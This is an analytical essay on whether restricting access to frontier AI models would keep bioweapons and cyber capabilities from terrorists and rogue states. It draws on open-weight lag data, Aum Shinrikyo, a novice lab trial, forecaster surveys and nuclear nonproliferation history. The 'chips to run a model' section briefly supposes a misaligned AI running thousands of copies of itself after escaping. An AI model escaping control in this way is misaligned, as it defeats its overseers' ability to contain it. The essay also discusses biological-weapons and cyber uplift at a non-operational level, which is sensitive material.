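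In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, matched the cyber capabilities that the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Barry used Epoch AI's cyber index rather than AISI's tests, so his result does not show that the gap has widened since those tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British institute and its American counterpart, found that Kimi K3, another leading Chinese model, was significantly less capable than the newest closed models.

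These figures count from a closed model's public release, but its developer may have had it privately for months, so the full delay between a model's first appearance and wide availability is longer. The lag also grows between open-weight releases, from 64 days when the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out to 93 a month later. It varies by skill too. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* mentions a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results, so we can't use them to estimate how long a restriction on biological help would last.

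A short lag can also mean a large difference in ability if the best models are improving quickly. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the leading closed model scored 65 points on another general index and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47.

Tom's Hardware also suggests that the lag could grow to nine months, because Chinese companies are finding it harder to rent advanced chips and to distil American models. It cites a Reuters report that the maker of the GLM models has postponed releases for lack of chips. The latest measurements do not yet show a nine-month lag. If this estimate proves right, chip controls will have indirectly slowed the spread of AI to terrorists by holding back the companies whose models they might download.

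### The decision to publish

Even as costs fall, model weights reach the internet only if someone publishes them or lets them leak. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* notes that the leading American laboratories keep even their older models closed, partly for fear of distillation. The institute wants them to release capable models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations, in return for legal protection when they cooperate on security.

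Some companies have become less willing to publish their models' weights. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*, a Japanese account of research by the analyst firm RedMonk, gives the example of Meta. Meta released the weights of Llama 2 on the day it announced the model, released those of Llama 3.1 96 days after the announcement, and then kept Muse Spark closed. RedMonk finds that companies generally wait longer to release weights than they used to, and that they now delay more for commercial reasons than for safety reviews. Moonshot AI has also tightened its licence terms.

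If every capable developer stopped publishing its models, a group that could neither steal nor distil one would have to wait until it could afford to train its own. On the cost estimates above, that would take years instead of months. But it would be hard to get every developer to stop. According to @IT, China treats open-weight models as a route to leadership in AI and supports their developers through measures such as a state fund of about $8 billion. When the White House threatened action against Chinese models in July 2026, 235 companies, including OpenAI and Google, signed a letter against restricting open models.

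### Better models for defenders

Because of the performance effect, defenders with access to frontier models should have better tools than attackers who rely on older ones. A company could use this year's model to find flaws in its software before attackers got an open-weight equivalent. Pilz and colleagues think this could work in cybersecurity, but they warn that biotechnology may favour attackers so heavily that even a superior model would not be enough. Toner accepts that it can work to some extent as part of a wider defence.

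Even in cybersecurity, having the better model does not protect users until they receive the repair. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model months behind the frontier, produced working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users.

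### The chips to run a model

Running a downloaded model can require expensive hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed, which is too many for a home computer to be practical. Even if each parameter took up only half a byte, the weights would fill 1.4 terabytes, about as much as 18 of Nvidia's H100 chips can hold in memory. Those chips would cost over $600,000 at roughly $35,000 each, the price implied by the Californian smuggling case.

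That would deter a lone attacker but perhaps not a wealthy cult, and renting is far cheaper. AISI estimates that one long run of its simulated network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed models. But a renter depends on a hosting company, which could notice what he was doing and cut him off.

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips caught up with the performance of frontier models within a year.

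Chips are a bigger obstacle to someone who wants to run thousands of copies of a model, as a government might in a cyber campaign or a misaligned AI might after escaping. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, leaving about 18% for all other countries combined. However, the capacity added each quarter doubles about every nine months, so even a small share of the total provides more computing power each year.

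### What a few months are worth

Toner opposes trying to block the spread of a given AI capability indefinitely, but she supports modest measures to delay it. She calls the time before a capability spreads an "adaptation buffer" because defenders can use it to prepare. AISI likewise describes the lag between frontier and open-weight models as a short window for cyber defenders.

The value of a delay depends on what happens during it. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that the yearly chance is 5%, or about 40% over ten years, and that the danger begins only when a capability becomes widely available. A restriction that delays availability by four months, and changes nothing else, lowers the ten-year chance to 39%. A three-year delay lowers it to 30%. If defenders used the four months to halve the yearly chance, the ten-year chance would fall to about 22%. Most of that reduction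 would come from the defences, and would remain even if they arrived a little late.

A short delay is worth more when the danger is greatest just after a capability spreads. That may be true of software flaws, which defenders can often repair within weeks of learning about them. It is less likely to be true of a pathogen whose vaccine would take years to develop.

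## Could terrorists succeed without restricted AI?

As far as anyone knows, no terrorist has started an epidemic, set off a nuclear bomb or killed thousands of people with poison. A few have tried, and the group that tried hardest had scientists, plenty of money and several years to work.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo began as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s and grew into an apocalyptic cult with about 10,000 members in Japan. The nonproliferation scholar Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, calls its biological weapons programme the most extensive yet discovered outside a government. In 1995, US senator Sam Nunn said that the cult had amassed about $1 billion by getting followers to hand over their assets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Vulnerable to Cult Attacks, Sen. Nunn Says*. The cult spent only a small part of this on weapons of mass destruction, about $60 million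 adjusted for inflation, according to Righetti (2025) in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*.

The cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, at first predicted an apocalypse that his followers could help prevent. Later he taught that they alone would survive it, and finally that they should hasten it. The last change seems to have followed the 1990 parliamentary elections, in which the cult spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes. According to *A Review of the Question of WMD Terrorism*, from the University of Maryland, Asahara hoped to start a war between Japan and the United States and topple the Japanese government.

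Between 1990 and 1993, Aum Shinrikyo tried to make botulinum toxin and anthrax, and released what it had made in and around Tokyo. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack*, a study of an earlier case, mentions ten failed attempts by Aum. Nobody appears to have fallen ill, not even the members who accidentally exposed themselves. Bleek thinks the cult probably never had a dangerous form of either bacterium. He argues that even with one, the cult would have struggled to grow the bacteria, protect its own people and spread what it made. Asahara, the cult's leader, came to believe that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

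The cult had more success with chemical weapons. In March 1995, members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed 14 people, far fewer than a superweapon could kill.

Fear of leaving a record may have kept Aum from using its best source of bacteria. No supplier had refused to serve the cult, but it chose not to order from legitimate collections, presumably because investigators could have traced the order after an attack. It apparently tried to steal a strain, failed, and then settled for a vaccine strain from a sympathiser. If companies keep records of what people ask their AI models, a cautious group might similarly avoid using those models.

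The police came close to discovering the programme without realising it. In 1990, they arrested three of the cult's leaders for land fraud, and the cult, expecting a raid, dismantled its weapons facilities. In 1993, neighbours complained about a foul smell from a cult building. Officers collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

Two other attacks had more effect. In 1984, members of the Rajneeshee religious movement in Oregon contaminated food with *Salmonella*, infecting 751 people and putting 45 in hospital, but killing no one. According to *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, the attackers wanted to incapacitate people briefly, not to kill them. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a government biodefence researcher who had access to the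 bacteria at work.

### Lack of means or lack of motive?

Righetti writes that the most common explanation for the absence of epidemic terrorism is technical difficulty, which is also partly why people seldom attempt it. Another explanation is that few terrorists want to start an epidemic. Most have a cause, supporters and a particular enemy, and a contagious disease would not spare their supporters. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* cites an estimate that biological attacks make up 0.02% of all terrorist attacks, and notes that terrorist groups strongly prefer conventional weapons. These are easier to obtain and often deadlier. Omar Mateen, who had no training from a terrorist group, shot and killed 49 people in an Orlando nightclub in 2016, about ten times as many as the anthrax letters killed.

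If would-be mass killers have lacked only the means, an AI that supplies the means is dangerous, and keeping it from them is valuable. The danger and the value of a restriction are both smaller if these people have lacked the motive.

The historical record fits both explanations. Terrorists may prefer bombs partly because they expect biological weapons to fail. Aum clearly had the motive to use biological weapons, since it returned to them after they had failed, even though it had bought assault rifles, equipment for making more and a military helicopter. The Islamic State had about 30,000 fighters and could tax more people than live in New York City, but it produced only crude chemical weapons. That suggests more advanced weapons are hard to make, although a group that wants to govern also has a reason to avoid starting a plague that could kill its own subjects.

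### Could AI bring ability and motive together?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that people able to cause mass destruction have rarely wanted to. He says someone who can make a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a stable, disciplined personality. Such a person has much to lose and seldom wants to kill strangers. A disturbed loner may want to, but usually can't acquire the skill. Amodei fears that AI will give the loner a virologist's ability and so remove an accidental protection against such attacks.

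If people who can already make a biological weapon are less likely than others to want to use one, AI could increase the risk of an attack by a larger factor than it increases the number of capable people. In an invented example, 10,000 of 100 million adults have the skill to make a biological weapon. One in a million of these experts would want to use it, compared with one in 100,000 of everyone else. On average, 0.01 people would have both the skill and the motive. If AI gave the skill to 1% of the others, the number of capable people would rise about a hundredfold, but the number who also had the motive would rise about a thousandfold, to ten. This assumes that AI helps would-be killers as easily as it helps anyone else.

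Amodei thinks the best objection to his argument is that bad actors may not use AI to make biological weapons even if it would help them. A disease may infect the person who releases it, is hard to aim at chosen victims, and doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent people. Making one might also take months of patient work, even with an AI giving instructions at every step.

He considers this weak protection. Motives can change, and ideological terrorists such as the 9/11 hijackers have been willing to spend a long time preparing. He thinks an attack is unlikely to happen as soon as many people become able to carry one out, but that the risk becomes serious when added up over millions of people and several years.

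### Tacit knowledge

Laboratory work requires tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain through practice and cannot fully write down, such as an experienced baker's ability to tell by touch when dough is ready. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led a study based on interviews with members of Aum, said that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", whereas someone with the right training can make a chemical weapon by following a recipe (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

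Tacit knowledge can be very specific. The head of Aum's biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology, but according to Bleek he lacked practical knowledge of working with bacteria.

Citing *Barriers to Bioweapons*, a 2014 book by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, Righetti writes that non-experts have trouble adapting written instructions to their own laboratory, which takes trial and error. Righetti adds that sources disagree about how hard this is. New technology may have made it easier, but many experts still think it is difficult.

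An AI model might supply some of this knowledge by coaching the user. Amodei compares this to technical support, where the user describes what went wrong, gets a suggestion and tries again, perhaps for weeks or months. Researchers can test whether such coaching works in a real laboratory.

### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest such test, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in a well-equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. The participants attempted five tasks that together modelled making a virus from its known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the stand-in. A randomly chosen half could use the internet but no AI. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic,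 Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers. Apart from safety training, nobody taught either group how to do the work.

Only 5 of 76 people in the internet group (6.6%) and 4 of 77 in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks. This difference could easily be chance. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks and got further through almost all the intermediate steps. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled the data and estimated that AI made success in a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have hindered people slightly, made no difference or more than doubled their chances.

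The trial was also too small to settle whether AI helps novices through the whole sequence. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculate that, because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Some of the results support the idea that tacit knowledge is a barrier. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because people learn manual skills better by watching than by reading. The models often made mistakes when analysing genetic sequences, and a novice may not notice them. But more than half of the internet group learned to grow human cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because it relies on tacit knowledge. Some laboratory skills may be easier to learn without a teacher than sceptics assume.

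Amodei reports that Anthropic's measurements from about the same time showed models "perhaps doubling or tripling" the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. The range that Hong and colleagues found includes a doubling but not a tripling, though the two groups may have measured different things.

Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the worst that frontier models could do. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it cannot show how much later models would help. But it also made the work easier than it would be for a terrorist, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one project.

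The trial is also weak evidence about a group like Aum, which had scientists and several years to work. Hong and colleagues suggest that trained people may benefit more from AI because they can ask precise questions and recognise wrong answers.

The age of the models makes the trial useful for judging access restrictions. Open-weight models soon catch up with closed ones, so anyone can now download a model at least as capable overall as those in the trial, though not necessarily in biology. The AI group faced no classifiers, so its members were in roughly the position of a terrorist using an open-weight model from around the end of 2025. Judging by the trial, such a terrorist would probably have failed.

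### What do forecasters expect?

Most forecasters overestimated how much AI would help the novices. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*: biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The virologists were the least accurate, with medians of 30% and 40%.

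The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a survey by Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The experts estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how various advances in AI would change that chance. In his own study, Righetti estimated the yearly chance that a lone attacker, or a group of up to five people, would start an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. The table shows the experts' median estimates and Righetti's estimates.

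| Source | Assumed AI ability | Baseline, per year | With that ability | With safeguards as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | Matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 0.3% | 1.5% | no figure |
| Williams and colleagues | Enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 0.3% | 1.25% | 0.4% |
| Righetti | Enables a further 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helps them plan an attack | 0.15% | 1.0% | no figure |

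Together, the safeguards in the second row would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. AI companies would have to keep the weights of frontier models private and protect the models against jailbreaks, and companies that make DNA to order would have to screen their customers and orders. The estimate does not show how much of the benefit would come from restricting AI. The experts' figures also cover all epidemics caused by people, not just those caused by terrorists.

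OpenAI's o3 had met the condition in the first row by April 2025, when it matched the top team of virologists. Most participants had not expected this until after 2030. Taken literally, the experts' estimates imply that the yearly risk should then have been about 1.5%. But Parry and colleagues later surveyed forecasters who put the risk of a similar outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%, and at 0.2% once they knew the results of the trial. The panels were different, so the comparison is loose, but forecasters may react more strongly to an imagined test score than to a real one.

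Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters what their estimates would be if a later trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. The median was 0.7%.

All these numbers are judgements about something that has never happened. Righetti's 90% range for the yearly risk of an attack with AI help is 0.15% to 13%. The low end equals his central estimate without AI help, and the high end would make an attack likely within a decade.

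### The history of false alarms

In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, the defence analyst Mauroni thinks that warnings about AI and bioterrorism overstate the danger, as earlier warnings about bioterrorism did. He draws on a 2005 critique by Milton Leitenberg, who accused studies of bioterrorism of using spurious statistics and greatly exaggerating how easy an attack would be. Mauroni accepts that an AI without safeguards could help someone to handle, grow and store a pathogen, but thinks that obtaining the right pathogen and spreading it effectively would remain big obstacles. He also asks why an angry loner would go to this trouble when he could buy a rifle, and challenges those who warn of the danger to name a terrorist group that plans such an attack.

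Past predictions give good reason to be suspicious of warnings about terrorists using weapons of mass destruction. In a 2005 survey by the American senator Richard Lugar, experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%. Such attacks did happen, on a loose definition, when al-Qaeda in Iraq set off crude chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007, but the explosions did far more harm than the gas. According to *A Review of the Question of WMD Terrorism*, several public figures predicted after 2001 that terrorists would cause mass casualties with such weapons within five or ten years. Those predictions were wrong. Exaggerated fears have also done harm, as when the belief that Iraq might give weapons of mass destruction to terrorists helped lead the United States into war in 2003.

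But this record of 25 years without an attack is strong evidence against the most alarming forecasts and almost none against the recent, lower ones. If the chance of an attack were 50% every five years, the chance of getting through 25 years without one would be only 3%. At 0.3% a year it would be 93%, and at 1.5% a year it would be 69%. Most of those 25 years also came before AI could help anyone in a laboratory.

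In their study of Aum, Danzig and his co-authors compared the danger from extremist groups to Russian roulette, since most groups turn out to be harmless but a few do not (CNAS, 2011). Bleek thinks that Aum failed as much through its own bungling as through the difficulty of the task, and that a later group might be more competent. Mauroni's challenge to name a group is hard to meet, but the absence of a known plot is weak evidence that there is none, since Japanese police held samples from Aum's anthrax release for about two years without knowing what they had.

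Some critics accept that AI could help terrorists but think that companies focus on the wrong threats. Mauroni quotes Rebecca Hersman and Cassidy Nelson, who argue that AI companies concentrate on a lone attacker with a pandemic virus and neglect organised groups, chemical weapons and explosives. The limited evidence on how terrorists use AI supports this view. Former members of the Nigerian militant group Boko Haram told a researcher that they had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives, but they did not describe any work on weapons of mass destruction.

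### How much does restriction change?

Even a rich group with trained scientists has not come close to acquiring a superweapon without AI. The claim that terrorists would get one without access to the best models therefore depends on the AI they can still obtain.

Restricting AI would do little to stop a specialist like Ivins, who already had the skill and the material and would probably have passed any company's vetting. But there are few such people, and if Amodei's argument is right, probably very few of them want to kill on a large scale.

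A restriction would hinder an untrained loner most, because he has nobody else to teach him. If filters block him on the leading services, he can turn to an open-weight model. The trial suggests that the models of mid-2025 would not have been enough. Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.1 implies that newer closed models could help him, at least if he has some technical background. If that is right, the restriction protects against him only until an open-weight model can give the same help.

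A group like Aum is harder to judge. It could have afforded the hardware to run a large open-weight model, and its scientists might have used one well. With a model's help, they could have discovered that their product was harmless and found out why. But a model could not have made Asahara patient, and Bleek describes the cult's weapons projects as suffering from short attention spans and a neglect of technical problems. Restricting access to the best models would do more to slow such a group than to stop it.

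Righetti's central estimates for the annual chance of an epidemic attack by lone attackers are 1.0% with AI help and 0.15% without it. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such attack would be 9.6% with that help and 1.5% without it, so a restriction that kept the help from them for the whole decade would prevent most of the danger. If an open-weight model offered the same help after four months, the ten-year chance would be 9.3%, almost the same as with no restriction.

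## Would rogue states get there anyway?

Governments have repeatedly built weapons of mass destruction, mostly long before AI could help them. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) cites historical reviews that list seven state biological weapons programmes before 1945 and nine between 1945 and 1994. At least one was active in most years of the last century. A terrorist group has to hide its weapons work from the police, whereas a government can employ scientists in a state institute.

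### The Soviet Union

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans states from developing or keeping biological weapons. The Soviet Union joined that year but continued its weapons programme until 1992. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, then head of biosecurity at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated in an interview with 80,000 Hours that the programme employed tens of thousands of scientists in the 1970s and 1980s and took up to 1% of the Soviet defence budget. The scientists worked on smallpox, which is highly contagious, and created strains of plague that resisted many antibiotics.

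The convention has no inspectors. Its members promise to send each other yearly reports on relevant research, but according to the US State Department (2025), only about 110 of the 186 members did so in 2024. The Soviet Union could cheat for 17 years because nobody had the right to inspect its institutes.

The Soviet Union was a superpower, and no pariah state could afford a programme of that size. North Korea is a better guide to what a rogue state can do.

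### North Korea

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1985, promising not to build nuclear weapons. In 1994, it agreed with the United States to stop producing plutonium, but the deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003, as Sada El-Balad's *سلاح نووي خارج السيطرة.. وكالة الطاقة الذرية عاجزة أمام كوريا الشمالية* recounts, and tested a nuclear device in 2006. USNI News' *Report to Congress on North Korea’s Nuclear Weapons and Missile Programs* (2026) counts six tests up to September 2017, with increasing estimated yields.

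The US Congressional Research Service updated its report on North Korea's weapons programme in October 2026. According to 김, in *미국 의회조사국 ‘북한의 극초음속 미사일 시험과 러시아 밀착 심화’ 강조*, the report cites outside experts who think the country has enough nuclear material for up to 90 warheads and has assembled about 50.

North Korea is the best evidence for the claim that rogue states would get superweapons anyway. It is small, poor and isolated, yet it built a nuclear arsenal without AI, despite United Nations sanctions that even China and Russia voted for. But 21 years passed between its promise not to build a bomb and its first test, and it froze its plutonium production for eight of those years. The restrictions may therefore have delayed the bomb, even though they didn't prevent it.

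Russia, which once enforced the sanctions on North Korea, may now be helping it. According to USNI News, the commander of US forces in Korea said in April 2025 that Russia was sharing more nuclear and missile technology with North Korea in return for help in the war against Ukraine.

### Iraq

Iraq built chemical weapons, used them against Iranian troops in the 1980s, and killed thousands of Kurdish civilians with them at Halabja in 1988. It also ran a biological weapons programme from 1974 to 1990, but its scientists had trouble turning their anthrax into a more dangerous form (Sandbrink 2023, *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*).

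Iraq never built a nuclear weapon. In 1981, Israel bombed Osirak, an Iraqi reactor that it feared would supply material for a bomb. Iraq then started a larger, secret effort to enrich uranium. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that the raid made Iraq's leaders more determined to have a bomb. Iraq still had none in 1991, when an American-led coalition drove its army out of Kuwait. Inspectors then found that Iraq's nuclear programme had been more advanced than Western intelligence agencies believed.

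The peace terms gave those inspectors the right to search the country, and they dismantled what they found. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its remaining chemical weapons in 1991.

Military defeat and intrusive inspections stopped Iraq's weapons programme after export controls alone had failed to. Iraq had bought much of its equipment from Western companies. Restrictions on AI resemble export controls, so the Iraqi case is only modest evidence for them. It does show that slowing a government down can be valuable, because something else may stop its programme before it has a weapon.

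### How many states tried to get the bomb?

In 1963, US president John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. Philipp Bleek's 2017 survey, *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, lists 31 countries that at least explored acquiring nuclear weapons. Ten of them succeeded, and one, South Africa, later gave its weapons up.

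Five of the ten countries that have built nuclear weapons had tested one before the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and South Africa joined after dismantling its weapons. North Korea is the only country to have joined and later built a bomb.

This record probably makes the treaty look more effective than it is, because a government that doesn't want nuclear weapons loses little by promising not to build them. Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016), in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, tried to correct for this by estimating how willing each government was to join treaties in general. They still found that NPT members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

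Sanctions raise a similar selection problem. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Nicholas Miller argues that they work mostly as threats. Since the late 1970s, governments that depend on the United States have known that they could lose American trade or aid if they started a weapons programme, so few have done so. The United States therefore imposes sanctions mainly on governments that had little to lose, and these usually continue their programmes. Anyone who judges nonproliferation only by famous cases such as North Korea will think it fails, because they leave out the countries it stopped.

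If Miller is right, the objection to restrictions is partly true. Nonproliferation has worked least well against isolated governments, the ones this dispute is about, but it has kept the number of nuclear-armed rogue states to one.

Nuclear controls also have advantages that AI controls lack. A bomb needs scarce material that inspectors can look for. According to Sada El-Balad, the International Atomic Energy Agency drew conclusions about 179 of the 190 states it checked for 2025. No agency inspects AI models in this way.

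The nuclear nonproliferation system is under strain. The Arms Control Association warned in *Diplomats Prepare for Difficult Nonproliferation Treaty Conference* (2026) that agreement at the treaty's review conference would be hard to reach after the American and Israeli war against Iran. The conference failed, as Flatoff, Liang and Clarke (2026) report in *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle*.

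### Who has biological weapons programmes now?

In April 2025, the State Department published its findings on four countries. All four have joined the Biological Weapons Convention.

| Country | Joined | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1975, as the Soviet Union | Has an offensive programme, which it took over from the Soviet Union |
| North Korea | 1987 | Has an offensive programme, and has had biological weapons capabilities since at least the 1960s |
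| Iran | 1973 | Has not given up its intention to do offensive research; it is unknown whether its leaders have ordered it to keep the option open |
| China | 1984 | Does toxin research that raises concerns; may not have eliminated its historical programme |

Of these, only North Korea and Iran are rogue states in the sense used here. The State Department thinks North Korea can produce bacteria, viruses and toxins for military use and can edit genes.

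These are one government's judgements about its adversaries, and it keeps some of its evidence secret. The United States was badly wrong about Iraq's weapons in 2003. It also defines a biological warfare programme broadly. Research, suitable facilities or military training can each count if the country's leaders have approved an effort to acquire weapons. The finding on North Korea therefore does not mean the country has a stockpile ready to use.

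If the finding is correct, though, North Korea started its biological programme decades ago, so restricting AI could only affect how good the weapons become.

### Why states want these weapons

Small states want superweapons mainly to survive. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon explains that until 1945, a country had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities, so a poor country without a strong ally was nearly helpless against a great power. Nuclear weapons let a poor country threaten those cities directly. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but Fearon thinks its weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

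Recent history supports this reasoning. Iraq had no nuclear weapons when the United States overthrew its government. Libya gave up its weapons programmes in 2003, and its leader fell in 2011 after NATO bombed his forces. According to USNI News, a 2025 US intelligence assessment found that North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, regards nuclear weapons as a "guarantor of regime security" and does not intend to give them up. A government with this motive will accept great hardship to get a weapon, so a restriction that only makes the work harder is unlikely to deter it.

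States also use their weapons to coerce. In a September 2026 statement, North Korea threatened the United States and South Korea over their cooperation against weapons of mass destruction (Reddy 2026, *North Korea warns US-ROK WMD cooperation could trigger nuclear response*). Such threats may make other countries more cautious, but they have not won North Korea any South Korean territory.

Biological weapons can serve as a cheaper supplement. According to NK News, the State Department's 2024 report described North Korea's biological programme as a way to offset American and South Korean superiority in other areas. Snyder-Beattie thinks the Soviet Union saw its contagious weapons partly as a way to guarantee retaliation if an enemy struck first. A government that expects to use such weapons only after its own country has been destroyed has less reason to fear blowback.

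A programme can also outlast its purpose. Snyder-Beattie points out that weapons institutes want funding and develop a culture of trying to invent the nastiest possible agents, whether or not the army has a use for them.

Other governments have lost interest in biological weapons, although they had the skills to make them. Britain, Canada, France and the United States all ended their offensive biological programmes between 1957 and 1972. The United States developed biological weapons in the 1960s but never included them in its war plans, because they did not keep for long and might have harmed its own troops.

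### Deterrence, blowback and accidents

A government is easier to deter than a terrorist group, because others can strike back at its capital, armed forces and leaders. Sandbrink thinks Iraq probably held back its biological weapons because it feared retaliation and was unsure they would work.

Deterrence protects countries that can retaliate, or that have an ally who will, much better than it protects anyone else. Iraq used chemical weapons against Iranians and Kurds, who could not retaliate in kind, but not against the nuclear-armed coalition in 1991. Japan likewise used biological weapons against China in the Second World War, and one of the resulting outbreaks killed an estimated 30,000 people.

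Millett and Snyder-Beattie count 18 cases between 1915 and 2000 in which states used or may have used biological weapons. That is about one every five years, but most came before the Biological Weapons Convention, often during great-power wars. They roughly estimate a 10% chance of such an attack each year, and most would be far smaller than a pandemic.

Nuclear deterrence could also weaken as arsenals grow. *Kim Jong Un Wants Tactical Nuclear Weapons ‘Across Multiple Domains’* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Kim said North Korea should use tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, "across multiple domains for different missions". The quote comes from North Korean state media, which may be exaggerating. But spreading such weapons among more units would give more people the chance to fire one by mistake or without permission.

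Snyder-Beattie attributes more than 80% of the catastrophic risk from state biological weapons programmes to accidental or unauthorised release. He argues that a government would be about as reluctant to launch a contagious weapon as a nuclear one, whereas weapons laboratories have had many accidents. Soviet scientists testing a smallpox weapon over the sea infected people on a fishing boat, and the authorities had to quarantine and vaccinate people who came into contact with the boat when it returned. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people.

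Snyder-Beattie says his estimates rest on rough judgement and should not be taken too literally. As an argument against his own view, he says that a government that deliberately released a contagious weapon would probably do so during a nuclear war, when other countries would be least able to cope.

If he is right about the 80%, even perfect deterrence would remove less than a fifth of the risk from these programmes, because threats of retaliation cannot prevent accidental leaks. A restriction that kept a government from making a more contagious pathogen would also reduce the harm from an accident.

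### What would restricted AI add?

In June 2026, Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced actors who sought chemical or biological weapons, but that it had not reached the company's threshold for helping to create novel ones. A rogue state is a well-resourced actor, but how much AI helps it depends on what it can already do. If a government already has a 90% chance of making a known weapon, AI can raise that chance by at most ten percentage points. AI could raise the chance of success much more on a harder project that would probably fail without it.

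Sandbrink distinguishes two types of AI that affect these projects differently. Chatbots, such as Claude, make biological weapons easier to develop by explaining existing knowledge and helping with laboratory work. Biological design tools, which are programs trained on biological data, help scientists design proteins and may one day help them design whole organisms. These tools raise the maximum possible harm, because they could help skilled people make something worse than any natural disease.

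Chatbots help novices most, so they should make less difference to North Korea than to a terrorist. They could still help a government with few specialists solve problems its own staff cannot. Iraq's difficulties with anthrax are a possible example.

Chatbots could also make a weapons programme easier to hide. Sandbrink writes that the difficulty of coordinating large teams in secret limited the Soviet and Iraqi programmes. If AI agents could do much of the research, a government would need fewer scientists. Millions of dollars' worth of chips are easier to conceal than an institute with thousands of employees, and fewer people could defect or reveal the programme.

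Design tools could change a government's motives as well as its abilities. A weapon that spread predictably, or affected only a chosen region or population, would remove some of the reasons the United States and Iraq had for not using theirs. Sandbrink suggests that this could make biological weapons more attractive to states, though he acknowledges that the idea is speculative. Populations mix and pathogens evolve, so a government could never be sure that its weapon would spare its own people, and it could not test the weapon realistically without risking an outbreak.

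Restricting access to chatbots does little to keep biological design tools from a rogue state. When Sandbrink wrote in 2023, developers often let anyone download these tools, and most took far less computing power to train than a frontier chatbot. But he expected that language models with extra training on biological data could become the most powerful design tools. If that happens, restricting frontier models would also restrict access to the most powerful design tools.

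Publicly available AI may be enough for some weapons work. The State Department thinks China can probably use it to advance work with biological weapons applications, but probably cannot make complex scientific equipment without Western innovation. If China struggles to make this equipment, a rogue state probably struggles more, so export controls on laboratory machines may slow a rogue state more than limits on AI do.

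Fearon thinks advanced AI might begin to make nuclear weapons, or at least radiological ones, accessible to more states. But North Korea already has nuclear weapons, and a state without them would still need enrichment plants, which spies and inspectors might find.

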